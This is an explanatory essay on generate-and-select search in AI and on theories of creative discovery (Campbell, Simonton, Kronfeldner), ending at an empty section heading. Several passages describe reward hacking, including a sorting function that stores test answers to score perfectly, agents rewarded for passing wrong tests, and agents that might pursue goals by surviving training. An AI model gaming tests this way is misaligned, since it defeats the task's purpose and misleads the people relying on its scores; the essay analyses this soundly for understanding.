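# Generate-and-select search and unanticipated AI strategies

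## How generate-and-select search works

Generate-and-select search solves problems by proposing many candidate solutions and keeping the ones that score best. A generator proposes the candidates. It may be a rule that makes random changes to a design, or a language model that writes programs. A selector then scores, accepts or rejects them, and is called a verifier if it only accepts or rejects. The sampling breadth, written N, is the number of candidates the system draws before it returns one or starts the next round. Programmers have long called this method "generate and test", and several systems now use it to look for new mathematical constructions and faster software.

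Generate-and-select search sometimes returns solutions that nobody expected. Some are good ideas, while others get a perfect score without achieving the task's purpose. To see how both can happen, suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers into ascending order, and writes ten tests, each pairing an unsorted list with its sorted version. A language model, the generator, writes candidate functions. The selector runs each function on the ten lists and scores it from 0 to 10 by counting the correct outputs.

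### Four forms of search

The simplest procedure is best-of-N. The model writes N functions, the selector scores them all, and the system returns the highest scorer. The model writes each function independently, so the thousandth comes from the same distribution as the first. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a contest-programming system that uses this approach, with a limit of ten submissions per problem. Running the sampled programs on the example tests in the problem statement removed about 99% of them. That could still leave tens of thousands, so the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on further inputs, to avoid using several submissions on one idea. On about 10% of the problems, no sampled program passed the example tests, so the selector had nothing to choose from. A successor, AlphaCode2, generated over a million programs per problem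 and selected ten. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) reports that a freely downloadable model, using a similar procedure at large scale, achieved a gold-level result at that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils.

An evolutionary loop builds new functions from earlier ones that scored well. The system keeps an archive of functions it has already scored. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, the generator produces an altered copy, and the selector scores the copy. If the copy scores well enough, it joins the archive and may become a parent itself. In the classic version, the alteration is a random mutation, such as a swapped line or a changed number. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a newer version in which a language model receives the task and the parent and writes the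 complete new function, while the model's weights stay fixed.

The gain over best-of-N can be very large. Suppose a correct sorting function needs three particular changes to a starting program, and each has a one in a hundred chance of appearing in a given attempt. All three appear together about once in a million attempts. If each change raises the score by itself, the loop can keep each one as it appears, and finding all three takes at most 300 attempts on average. But if two of the changes add nothing to the score until the third is in place, the loop can't keep them and loses most of its advantage.

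Tree search links each candidate to the one it was made from, forming a tree, and estimates which branch is most promising to decide where to make the next attempt. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a version inspired by AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. Each program in the tree has a number that combines its score with a bonus for less-visited branches. The system picks the program with the highest number, has the language model rewrite it once, and then runs and scores the new version. It then updates the visit counts of all the new program's ancestors, which changes the numbers used for the next choice. Scores in this system levelled off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

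The estimate can also apply to work in progress. *Write, Execute, Assess* (2019) used a value function to guide a search over partly written programs, which an interpreter ran as they grew. A value function is a learned guess at how well a line of work will turn out. In the sorting task, a good one would favour a half-written function whose first loop already moves the smallest number to the front, even though it can't pass any tests yet. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the idea to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, which looked ahead through possible moves and scored the resulting positions with a formula that it adjusted through self-play.

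Reinforcement learning changes the generator. The model writes a batch of functions, the selector scores them, and a training step adjusts the model's weights to make the choices that led to high scores more likely in the next batch. Barto describes this as search combined with memory, in which the learner stores what worked in each situation so that later search becomes easier and may eventually become unnecessary. The population in an evolutionary algorithm is also a memory, but it does not usually link good actions to the situations in which they succeeded.

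Most reinforcement learning aims to produce a model that does well across many problems. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies it to one problem at a time. The model keeps training on its own attempts, and only the best solution counts. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's search system, instead prompts a model whose weights do not change. The paper's training runs cost a few hundred dollars per problem and set records on several problems, including an Erdős problem about overlapping sets and a contest to write fast code for graphics chips. Such training also reduces variety, because making rewarded behaviour more likely makes all other behaviour less likely. *CURIO* (2026) compared training on the task's reward alone with training that also rewarded curiosity. On two mathematical problems, the reward-only runs produced less diverse code at every stage shown.

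### Whether gradient training counts as selection

The training step in reinforcement learning usually uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It remains an open question whether this is a kind of selection. The online essay *Optimisation* lists gradient descent on Atari games as a selective process, alongside bacteria developing resistance to antibiotics. One commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection, and no competition. Another replied that one can treat it as choosing among all possible small steps, with the local slope as the criterion.

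Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) showed in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that randomly mutating a single neural network, with no population, can approximate gradient descent. Each round adds a random number with variance σ² to every weight. If the mutation changes the loss (the measure of error) by ΔU, the procedure accepts it with probability min(1, e^(−βΔU)), where β sets how strict the rule is. It always accepts mutations that lower the loss, and the more a mutation raises the loss, the more often it is rejected. Since mutations are equally likely in all directions, the average accepted mutation points toward lower loss. In the limit of small mutations, the weights follow gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise. The match is exact only in that limit, though simulations also showed it for larger mutations.

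In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) finds this result sound but of no use to biologists, because its acceptance rule comes from statistical physics. He starts instead from population genetics and shows that ordinary stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates asexual evolution when noise of a prescribed form is added to represent genetic drift. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, does so only after a change to its momentum term.

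Both results show that a process of trials can follow the same path as a gradient. They don't answer the objection in the comments, because a gradient step still doesn't try anything out. Barto instead distinguishes kinds of learning by the information the learner receives. Supervised learning is "instructional" because the system receives a label, which is the output it should have produced. In reinforcement learning, which is "selectional", the system has to produce alternatives and receives only an evaluation of them. By this criterion, a language model learns by instruction when it is trained to predict the next word of a text and by selection when it writes functions and receives scores, even if both kinds of training use gradients. This distinction is more useful for explaining surprises, because an evaluation can reward an output that nobody had thought of, whereas a label has to exist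 beforehand.

### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that at least one of N candidates is a correct solution. Let p be the probability that any single candidate is correct. One candidate fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent candidates all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If one function in a thousand sorts correctly, p is 0.001. The probability of getting at least one correct function is then about 0.10 with a hundred samples, 0.63 with a thousand, and 0.99 with five thousand. A solution that probably won't appear in a hundred samples will almost certainly appear in five thousand, so a result can look like a new ability when only N has changed. The returns also diminish, since the first thousand samples add 63 percentage points to the probability and the next four thousand add 36.

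Emadi (2026) stresses in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* that the formula requires independent candidates. Best-of-N with a fixed model meets that condition. In the other forms of search, p changes as the search goes on, and reinforcement learning is meant to raise it. When a model's p rises from 0.001 to 0.01, it needs a hundred samples instead of a thousand to reach the same 0.63 chance of at least one success. If p is exactly zero, no number of samples will produce a success.

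Researchers usually measure coverage over a whole set of tasks. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model attempt SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues. The share of issues it solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. That share is an average over issues of very different difficulty, so the single-task formula does not predict it. Coverage also counts a task as solved when the search generates a correct candidate but the selector does not choose it, so Emadi distinguishes coverage from the accuracy of the one answer a user receives.

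### Senses of "novel", and welcome and unwelcome surprises

A result can be novel in three ways: the generator had a low probability p of producing it, the designers did not have it in mind when they wrote the task and the tests, or nobody in the field had found it before.

A result can easily be novel in one of these senses and not in the others. A language model might answer the sorting task with an obscure method from an old textbook in half of its samples. The method would astonish a programmer who had never heard of it, but it is neither improbable under the model nor new. A random mutation rule might need ten million attempts to reach the most familiar sorting method, which would be improbable under that generator but not novel in any other sense.

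Each sense needs its own evidence. Repeated sampling can show that a result is improbable if one counts strategies rather than exact texts. Almost any particular long program is improbable word for word, and *CURIO* cautions that long pieces of code can differ on the surface without using different strategies. Showing that designers did not foresee a result requires a record of what they expected before the run. Whether a result is new to the field depends on the literature and on what the generator's training data contained. Emadi argues that newness to the field must be shown separately, since a high score does not prove it, and that importance requires more than novelty.

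From here on, an unanticipated strategy means a high-scoring solution that the designers did not foresee, whether or not they welcome it. For example, the search might return a function that sorts by an unusual and very fast method, which delights the programmer. It might instead return a function that sorts nothing, but stores the ten test lists with their answers and returns the matching answer when given one of those lists. The second function is an example of reward hacking, or specification gaming, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Both functions pass all ten tests and score 10, so further selection on that score cannot separate them.

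Flawed tests can even make the honest solution score lower than a dishonest one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a second model. If some of the test cases are wrong, an agent that passes only the correct ones gets less reward than an agent that also passes the wrong ones. Reward hacking is not always a surprise, since a programmer who has seen stored answers before may well expect them.

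### Selected for an outcome, or guided by a prediction of it

Whether the function with the stored answers is the work of a cheat depends on how the function came about. *Optimisation* distinguishes two ways something can become very good at achieving an outcome. Predictions of how to achieve the outcome may guide its behaviour, as when a hacker works out a way into a secure system. Or a process may have selected the behaviour because it achieved the outcome, as with resistant bacteria, none of which foresaw the antibiotic. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* describes the mechanical difference: a selective process depends on the actual consequences of particular courses of action, while a predictive one models the expected consequences of many courses and searches among them.

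Confusing the two leads an observer into three errors, according to *Optimisation*, all of which appear in the sorting task. The observer may read intent into the result, but if a random mutation rule produced the stored answers, nothing in the process represented the tests or a plan to defeat them. The observer may also expect the success to carry over to new cases, as it would if the function were based on an understanding of sorting, but the function fails on the eleventh list. Finally, the observer may underestimate how much search took place. Twenty lines of code look like little work, but the selector may have discarded a hundred thousand other programs to find them.

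Most current systems mix the two. A language model that has the tests in its prompt can predict that stored answers would pass. If it then submits them, prediction inside the generator produced the hack, and the selector only let it through. Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* makes a related point about chess programs. A chess program gets one path through a real game, where every move counts, but it chooses each move by searching many possible moves in a model of the game. The quality of that search is limited by the model. Tree search over programs is also mixed, since it selects on real test scores but uses estimates to decide which attempts to make.

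Rewarded behaviour also does not reveal the motivation behind it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that quite different motivations can fit the same training rewards equally well. An agent might pursue reward itself, pursue a later goal that it can reach only by surviving training, or follow a collection of narrow habits. Agents of all three kinds could pass the same tests but behave very differently on a task that training never included.

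The literature is divided between three views of where unanticipated strategies come from. The first, given its classic form by the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that they come from variation and selection, because a search that runs enough trials and keeps the successes reaches ideas that nobody could have planned. The second is that they come from knowledge built into the generator, because useful candidates are too rare to turn up in any feasible number of trials unless something already favours them. The third is that they arise when the score differs from what the designers wanted and the search finds the gap.

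## The view that variation and selection explain discovery

In his 1960 paper "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes", Donald Campbell argued that people reach new ideas in two steps. They produce candidates without knowing which will work (blind variation), then keep the ones that do (selective retention). He thought every gain in knowledge came from the same two steps. If he was right, unanticipated strategies need no special explanation, because any search that goes beyond what the searcher already knew will produce some.

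The idea was already a century old when Campbell wrote about it. In 1855, four years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain wrote that great inventions depend so much on chance that an inventor's only hope is to run more experiments. Darwin bought Bain's book while writing the *Origin* but never read it. Campbell spent most of his paper quoting Bain and later writers with similar views, such as Ernst Mach and Henri Poincaré. He gave neither data nor a formal proof, as the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton noted in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013).

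### What Campbell meant by "blind"

Campbell required that candidates not depend on the circumstances in which they occur and that they be uncorrelated with the solution. A correct candidate is then no more likely to occur late in a series of trials than early, and no more likely to occur than any particular wrong one.

Cziko's *Universal Selection Theory* gives an example that meets both conditions. A thief with a stolen bank card needs its four-digit PIN. There are 10,000 possible codes, and a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. The thief needs about 5,000 guesses on average, whether he counts up from 0000 or picks untried codes at random. Counting up is systematic, so "blind" does not mean "random", although critics have often read it that way.

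### Why new knowledge needs unjustified trials

An inventor learns nothing new by building a design that they already know will work. When a design goes beyond what the inventor knows, they cannot be sure it will work, so they have to try it. In a passage that Cziko quotes, Campbell concludes that exploring the unknown "of necessity" involves "fumbling in the dark". Campbell later tried to replace the term "blind" with "unjustified", a word with a long history in the theory of knowledge, but the new term never caught on.

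The argument also answers the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how anyone can look for knowledge they don't yet have. On Campbell's account, searchers only need a way to recognise the answer when they find it. For example, a programmer who doesn't know how to write a sorting function can still write tests to check one.

But the argument shows only that a new idea might fail, while Campbell's definition requires that the attempts be uncorrelated with the solution. An experienced engineer's hunches might be right one time in three, when an arbitrary design would work one time in a million. The engineer still has to test each hunch, but the hunches are correlated with the solution.

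### Stored knowledge as a substitute for trials

Campbell answered that the engineer's hunches come from earlier trials. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a web essay that follows him, grants that people facing a practical problem rarely try things at random, because they expect some things to work and others not to. It attributes those expectations to remembered successes and failures from earlier trial and error. It then postulates that all non-blind action can be explained this way.

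Stored knowledge can also replace the trials themselves. Someone with a good mental model of the world can test an idea against it and reject a bad one after only a moment's thought. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called an animal that can do this a "Popperian creature", after Karl Popper. He called an animal that has to act to find out whether an idea works "Skinnerian", after the psychologist B. F. Skinner.

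Cziko gives several examples of things that come to fit their surroundings without selection. A locksmith can put a blank key into a lock and use the marks the lock leaves on it to cut a working key. Copying a program onto a second computer gives that computer a new ability at once. Backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients in a neural network, adjusts the network directly from its errors. But Cziko argues that copying passes on knowledge without creating any, and that a network stuck at a poor solution may have to start again from new random weights, which is a blind trial. He adds that any mechanism that can create knowledge by instruction must itself have come from earlier selection. Even so, he thinks Campbell goes too far if Campbell means that every such mechanism now works by selection. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in a paper that Bickhard completed after Campbell's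 death, claim only that variation and selection are "in general" the best explanation of fit.

Tracing knowledge back to earlier trials explains where it came from. By the same reasoning, a language model's good guesses are the stored results of trials that people made and wrote about. But this history doesn't determine how many trials a search needs today. Even if all knowledge ultimately comes from selection, a well-informed searcher may need only ten trials where an ignorant one needs ten million.

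### Popper's version

Karl Popper reached a similar view through the philosophy of science. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he described science as proposing bold guesses and trying to eliminate the false ones. He saw the same process in all living things: "From the amoeba to Einstein, the growth of knowledge is always the same."

Popper and Campbell were both arguing against an older theory, in which the mind passively absorbs regularities from repeated experience. In that theory, someone who sees enough white swans comes to believe that swans are white without having guessed anything. Popper held that the guess comes first and that experience can only refute it. The older theory describes another way knowledge could grow, so the claim that all knowledge grows by trial and elimination could be false. This counts against the charge, often made by critics of this school, that its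 central claim is empty.

### Simonton's formula

After fifty years of dispute over Campbell's theory, Simonton blamed both sides for never defining "creative" or "blind". His 2013 paper defines them with three numbers. Suppose a person facing a problem could come up with k different ideas. Each idea has:

- an initial probability p, the chance that the person will generate it;
- a utility u, the probability that it will eventually prove useful;
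- a prior knowledge v, the degree to which the person already knows its utility before testing it.

All three run from 0 to 1 and are subjective, since they describe one person's situation rather than the state of a field. The values of p for the k ideas add up to at most 1. This p belongs to a single idea, unlike the p in the coverage formula, which was the chance that a candidate is correct. When v is 0, the person does not know whether the idea will work. When v is 1, the person knows, and values in between represent a hunch.

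The creativity of an idea is

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

The three factors measure originality, usefulness and surprise, much as the US Patent Office requires an invention to be new, useful and non-obvious. Because the factors are multiplied, a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. This happens with a reinvented wheel, which isn't original, and with a bank safe made of soap bubbles, which isn't useful. Simonton illustrates surprise with the Pelton water wheel, which two people independently invented in identical form. One adapted it from an earlier device. The other came upon it by accident, found the result highly surprising, and was the only one to apply for a patent.

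The sightedness of an idea is

s = p × u × v,

and its blindness is 1 − s. An idea is fully sighted when it is certain to come to mind, certain to work, and already known to work. The sightedness of the whole set, written S, is the average of s over the k ideas.

A classic experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier provides two ideas to score. Two strings hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold both at once, and participants had to tie them together using objects in the room. An obvious solution was to lengthen one string with an extension cord. A less obvious one was to tie a pair of pliers to a string and set it swinging like a pendulum, and participants usually needed a hint before they thought of it. Suppose the extension cord has p = 0.8, u = 1 and v = 0.9, while the pendulum has p = 0.05, u = 1 and v = 0.1. Then:

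- for the extension cord, c = 0.2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.02 and s = 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.72;
- for the pendulum, c = 0.95 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.855 and s = 0.05 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.005.

The two ideas work equally well, but the routine one is highly sighted and the surprising one almost completely blind.

Simonton's general claim follows from the two formulas. For c to be close to 1, u must be near 1 and both p and v near 0, which puts s near 0 too because p and v are factors of it. When u = 1, c equals 1 − (p + v) + pv, and s equals pv. Since p + v is at least 2√(pv), the highest possible c for a given s is (1 − √s)². An idea with a sightedness of 0.25 can therefore have a creativity of at most 0.25, and one with a sightedness of 0.81 at most 0.01. A lower utility lowers this limit.

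This limits how creative an idea can be, but it doesn't rank ideas. Useless ideas score zero on both measures, so an idea can be completely blind and completely uncreative. Highly creative ideas all lie at the blind end of the scale, but so do many useless ones, and only testing can separate them.

Since utility, u, depends on the searcher's own standard of success, the formula can't be used to detect a faulty standard. If ten tests are the only measure of utility, a sorting function that stores the ten answers has a u of 1. If the function was also improbable and unforeseen, it counts as highly creative.

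### Whether the claim is true by definition

One objection is that Simonton has built his conclusion into his definitions. Creativity contains 1 − p and 1 − v, while sightedness contains p and v, so the two must diverge whatever real people do. Simonton raises this objection himself and asks whether his theory is true by definition, like the statement that all bachelors are unmarried.

Simonton replies that removing v from both formulas leaves creativity as (1 − p)u and sightedness as pu, which still move in opposite directions for equally useful ideas. He adds that replacing originality with novelty removes the conflict only on the odd assumption that the most novel ideas are the most likely to come to mind. He also argues that the shape of the relation is informative. When he plotted 10,000 random combinations of p, u and v, the points formed a rough triangle, with creativity uniformly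 low at the sighted end and ranging from none to very high at the blind end.

These replies show that the definitions are reasonable, but they don't test the theory. The triangle comes from applying the same formulas to random numbers, so it contains no information about people. To make the claim empirical, someone would have to show that the ideas people actually value came to them with low p and low v. Simonton quotes Michael Faraday, who said that even in the most successful cases, less than a tenth of a scientist's suggestions and hopes come to anything. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is only one scientist's recollection.

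*Universal Selection Theory* uses different grounds to defend Campbell's broader claim that trial and selection lie behind every increase in knowledge. It argues that this claim could have been false, because we can imagine a world where people gained new knowledge by prayer, meditation or the passive absorption that Popper rejected. This is a better defence than Simonton's, but it defends Campbell's claim and not the formula.

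### What Simonton changed in 2022

Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, revised the theory, admitted that some of his earlier work had distorted it, and withdrew two claims. The first was that the theory is Darwinian, although Campbell had avoided even citing Darwin. The second was that blind variations are random, which Campbell never required.

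He also redefined blindness so that it depends only on v. The less people know about an idea's utility in advance, the blinder the idea is. The 2013 formula could rate an idea as totally blind even when people already knew it was useless. For example, a modern chemist knows that phlogiston, an imaginary substance that eighteenth-century chemists used to explain burning, is useless as an explanation. For that chemist, the idea has p = 0, u = 0 and v = 1. Its sightedness is therefore 0, which makes it totally blind under the old formula but not blind at all under the new definition.

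The new definition also distinguishes creative ideas from other kinds of blind idea. A lucky guess comes to mind at once and works, but the person didn't know it would. A confident prediction that fails is also blind, and usually reveals a problem to solve. Idle tinkering produces improbable and mostly useless ideas, but because it doesn't filter anything out in advance, it sometimes produces a valuable one.

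The change makes the objection about definitions harder to answer. Creativity includes the factor 1 − v, and blindness now means low v, so creative ideas are blind almost by definition. Simonton accepts that anyone who rejects surprise as a criterion of creativity can reject the theory too. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) offer some independent support for the criterion and argue that all creative outcomes have a degree of "implausible utility". One of their examples is women's right to vote in the United States. Reformers first seriously proposed it in the 1840s, against strong opposition, and it became part of the Constitution only in 1920.

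### Evidence from careers

For decades the best-known evidence for the theory came from the careers of creative people. In 1985 Simonton began to study finished works instead of individual ideas, because works are much easier to count. The method compares the total number of works a person produces with the number that succeed. He expected the number of successes to rise with total output and the proportion of successes to stay the same. The second expectation became known as the equal-odds rule. If one work in ten succeeds, someone who produces 50 works can expect 5 successes, and someone who produces 200 can expect 20.

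Several later studies challenged the rule. In 2021, Boris Forthmann and colleagues showed that the two expectations are separate. If the person with 200 works has only 12 successes, greater output has still brought more successes, but the proportion of works that succeed has fallen from 10% to 6%.

Simonton no longer regards the equal-odds rule as a test of Campbell's theory. A published work has already survived its author's selection, so it reveals little about the candidates the author rejected. It also usually contains many ideas, and other people decide whether it succeeds. In addition, if every attempt has some chance of success, whether from luck or expertise, more attempts will bring more successes. Campbell's theory and rival theories therefore all predict a link between output and success.

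Laboratory results are closer to the thought trials Campbell had in mind. Simonton cites a 2015 study by Rex Jung and colleagues in which people who produced more ideas also tended to produce better ones. In a 2022 experiment, Malthouse and colleagues exposed people to randomness and found no effect on their creativity. Simonton answers that the theory never required randomness. That is true of Campbell's version, but Simonton's own version did require it for many years.

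### Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*

Sketches and drafts preserve some of the candidates that finished works leave out. In 2007, Simonton used Picasso's sketches for his 1937 painting *Guernica* to compare two accounts of how Picasso worked. If Picasso could tell in advance which ideas would work, the sketches should have improved steadily towards the final painting. If he could not, their quality should have gone up and down, and he should sometimes have returned to an idea he had put aside. Simonton found the second pattern, and the sketches also contained many more variations than the painting needed.

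The journal published the study with four commentaries, and a fifth followed a year later. One critic, Gabora (2013), argues that each sketch changed the standard by which Picasso judged the next, so he could not select among the sketches as rivals in the way that natural selection acts on animals alive at the same time.

Simonton's theory allows candidates to arrive one after another, so the sketches need not form a single generation. The changing standard is a more serious problem. If Picasso's aims shifted as he drew, a sketch that looks like a step backwards when compared with the finished painting may have brought him closer to what he wanted that day. The ups and downs would then be evidence of a changing goal rather than of ignorance about how to reach a fixed one. *Guernica* is also a favourable case for the theory, because Simonton expects blind variation to matter more in the arts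 than in the sciences.

He accepts that single cases can illustrate the theory but can't confirm it. He proposes collecting a large, representative sample of well-documented creative episodes. If highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first attempt, the theory would be false as an account of exceptional creativity. The sample would have to rely on surviving drafts, because creators' own accounts can mislead. Coleridge said *Kubla Khan* came to him whole in an opium dream, but the surviving evidence contradicts him. Elizabeth Bishop left more than a dozen heavily corrected drafts of *One Art*, a poem of 19 lines.

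### Why successes have to accumulate

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical point at which an AI system's abilities leap ahead while its good behaviour fails to keep up. He argues that open-ended progress needs three ingredients: generating variations, selecting those that work better, and building new variations on earlier successes. The third is a separate requirement because finding a good idea once does not sustain progress unless later ideas build on it. Byrnes finds all three ingredients in biological evolution, science and individual learning.

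Byrnes was replying to Quintin Pope, another writer on AI safety, who had explained humanity's rise by how much information people can pass to one another. Since language models can also take in and pass on a great deal, Pope saw no reason to expect a sudden jump in their abilities. Byrnes thinks this covers only the first ingredient, and that a system that spreads ideas without judging them, or judges them without building on the results, won't get far beyond what people already know. In the comments on the post, he points out that humans have had much the same brains for 100,000 years, yet in that time have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone outside the species improving them.

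In January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available models lacked the full combination. People who notice a mistake can change their beliefs permanently, and a scientific community can correct its textbooks. A language model could also notice a mistake, but outside training it kept the correction only within its context window, the limited text it can work with at one time. He warned that this might soon change, and some systems now keep what they learn outside the context window. The model in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* stores it in its weights, though only for a single problem.

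Byrnes also divides selection into two kinds. One is judgement by new evidence from outside, such as an experiment, a game result or a computer check of a proof. The other is "discernment", an internal sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else. Mathematicians built nearly all of their subject by discernment, without computer checks. Natural selection has only the first kind, and Byrnes thinks it works without the second only because it runs an extraordinary number of trials. He considers the objection that fields without hard evidence to correct them, such as moral philosophy, have made little progress in fifty years. He sees some truth in this but thinks it is far too strong.

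Discernment fits awkwardly with Campbell's theory. Byrnes observes that mathematicians' discernment keeps improving even when nothing outside corrects it, so it may not be just the stored result of their past successes and failures, as Campbell could say. Byrnes also observes that discernment affects which ideas people pursue as well as which they keep. A searcher with good discernment chooses the next trial partly because it looks likely to succeed, so the trial is not blind in Campbell's 1960 sense.

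## The view that prior knowledge guides discovery

An engineer whose hunches work one time in three needs far fewer trials than a novice who picks designs arbitrarily. The second view explains unanticipated strategies mainly by knowledge like the engineer's, which makes useful ideas more likely. Philosophers call this guided variation. Defenders of the view accept that searchers make mistakes and have to test their ideas, but they deny that the ideas are generated blindly.

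The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, argues that much of this dispute comes from confusing three meanings of "blind".

### Three meanings of "blind"

Kronfeldner takes her standard from evolutionary biology, so that nobody can redefine the word to make the comparison with evolution succeed. Biologists call mutation undirected when the chance of a particular mutation does not depend on whether it would help the organism. The philosopher Elliott Sober turned this into a test. Take a gene with two forms, A and a. Let f be the probability that A mutates into a, and b the probability that a mutates into A. Mutation towards a is directed only if

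f > b, and f > b because a is fitter than A.

The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose A mutates into a in three copies per million, while a mutates into A in one per million. These rates satisfy the inequality, but mutation rates often differ between the two directions for reasons unrelated to fitness. A biologist could check by moving the organisms to an environment where a is harmful. If the rates stay at three to one, the usefulness of a did not cause the difference, and the mutation is undirected.

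The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the same idea as coupling, the degree to which the factors that produce candidates are linked to the factors that select them. In standard evolutionary theory the coupling is zero. At 100%, every new trait would be useful from the start and selection would have nothing to do, which is roughly how Lamarck thought species adapt. The three meanings of "blind" are then:

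- **Random:** every candidate is equally likely, as when a thief with a stolen bank card picks PINs by lottery.
- **Undirected:** the coupling is zero. Some candidates may be much likelier than others, but not because they would succeed.
- **Unjustified:** the searcher does not know in advance whether a candidate will work. This rules out only a coupling of 100%.

The engineer's hunches are directed, because the engineer is more likely to think of useful designs, but they are also unjustified, because two out of three fail. A critic can therefore correctly call them guided, and a follower of Campbell can correctly call them blind. Campbell himself used "blind" in more than one sense. In 1960 he required that a correct candidate be no more likely than any particular wrong one, which amounts to equal probability, a standard that even genetic mutation does not meet. His later term, "unjustified",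 sets a much weaker requirement.

### Kekulé's benzene ring

Kronfeldner's main example is the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed in the 1860s that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. His extensive knowledge of chemistry and of how benzene behaves made some structures likely to occur to him and others very unlikely. The episode was directed because the knowledge that helped produce the idea also helped him judge it. It was also unjustified, because he could not be sure that a ring would fit until he had checked.

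His knowledge alone did not settle the outcome. Kronfeldner thinks that coincidental cues, which come from outside what the scientist regards as part of the problem, also contribute to such ideas, and that the scientist may have to revise some existing beliefs. This is how prior knowledge can guide a scientist to an idea that still surprises them.

Nobody knows exactly what went on in Kekulé's mind, so she looks elsewhere for evidence that prior knowledge guides discovery. The psychologist Howard Gardner found in case studies that famous creators had usually studied their field for about ten years before a major breakthrough. In laboratory studies, experts usually do better than novices on problems that need a creative solution. EURISKO, an early program built to make discoveries in many fields, needed considerable specialist knowledge to avoid producing masses of nonsense.

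Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin is a harder case for this view, because he was not looking for it. Kronfeldner answers that Fleming needed prior knowledge to see that the mould might be useful. But she admits that this makes the discovery guided only if recognising a lucky find counts as producing an idea. One could equally say that Fleming used his knowledge to select a candidate that had been produced by accident.

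### Three defences of the comparison with evolution

Defenders of blind variation mostly grant that knowledge guides discovery. They argue that discovery still resembles Darwinian evolution in some important way, but Kronfeldner rejects three versions of this argument.

Popper and Campbell fall back on the need for selection. As long as the coupling is below 100%, some ideas fail and someone has to reject them, so discovery is a selection process in a wide sense. Kronfeldner accepts this but finds it trivial, since it is as true of an engineer who needs three trials as of a novice who needs a million. It rules out perfect foresight and the passive absorption of theories from experience, but it doesn't explain how anyone comes up with a good idea.

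Edward Stein and Peter Lipton argued in 1989 that evolution is biased as well. Once an animal has half a wing, its descendants may evolve a full wing but are very unlikely to grow an arm there. Earlier selection produced the half-wing, just as earlier testing produced a scientist's knowledge, so guidance might be an ordinary effect of accumulated selection. Kronfeldner thinks this confuses the effects of past selection with coupling, which links new candidates to the factors selecting them now. The trees that giraffes feed on help to select giraffes, but earlier selection among giraffes did not produce the trees. A chemist's knowledge, however, comes from earlier testing, and the chemist also uses it to judge the next hypothesis. Coupling, rather than past selection, explains how that knowledge makes useful hypotheses more likely.

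This is a reply to the claim that discovery works like evolution, but it matters less to the question of how many trials a search needs. If current problems resemble past ones, a bias left over from past selection can save as many trials as coupling does. Their savings differ only when the problem changes.

The remaining defence of blind variation is that it happens unconsciously. Poincaré suggested that the unconscious mind shuffles many combinations and lets only promising ones into awareness, and Simonton built a theory on this idea in 1988. The ideas people notice would then look guided even though a blind process had produced them. Kronfeldner finds no good evidence for this. In experiments that Colleen Seifert and colleagues reported in 1995, people were no more likely to solve a problem after a longer break, although a longer break should allow more shuffling. They were considerably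 more likely to solve it if they had reached an impasse and then came across a relevant clue during the break. These results do not rule out unconscious shuffling, but they favour the explanation that a prepared mind makes use of a chance clue.

### Whether the two sides agree on the facts

Kronfeldner concludes that large parts of the debate are "much ado about nothing", because both sides accept guided variation and disagree only about whether to describe it in Darwinian terms. Popper had conceded by 1974 that variation is guided, and Simonton accepted this for problem-solving in the 2000s.

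Simonton's later work mostly supports her view. In 2022 he redefined blindness as a lack of prior knowledge about an idea's usefulness, which is very close to the "unjustified" meaning. In the same paper he states that an idea can be both "guided" and "blind", and he accepts that some searches are not blind, such as numerical methods that use the error in each answer to improve the next.

They still disagree about how strong the guidance is. Simonton cites Toulmin to support the claim that the production of ideas can become separate from the standards used to judge them. He expects almost no link between the order in which a person has ideas and the quality of those ideas. Strong guidance should instead produce a trend, with quality falling if experts try their best ideas first or rising if they learn from each failure. The disagreement is factual, and the large sample of creative episodes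 that Simonton proposed could settle it.

How much prior knowledge guides a search can also vary within one problem. When James Watson used physical models to work out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he knew that one of four arrangements had to be right, so he could expect to need two or three tries. Simonton notes that Watson did not use Chargaff's rules, known regularities in the amounts of the bases, which would have made the search far more sighted. The interesting quantity is how many trials a given piece of knowledge saves, which we can't learn from calling a search "blind."

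### Ideas that change as they form

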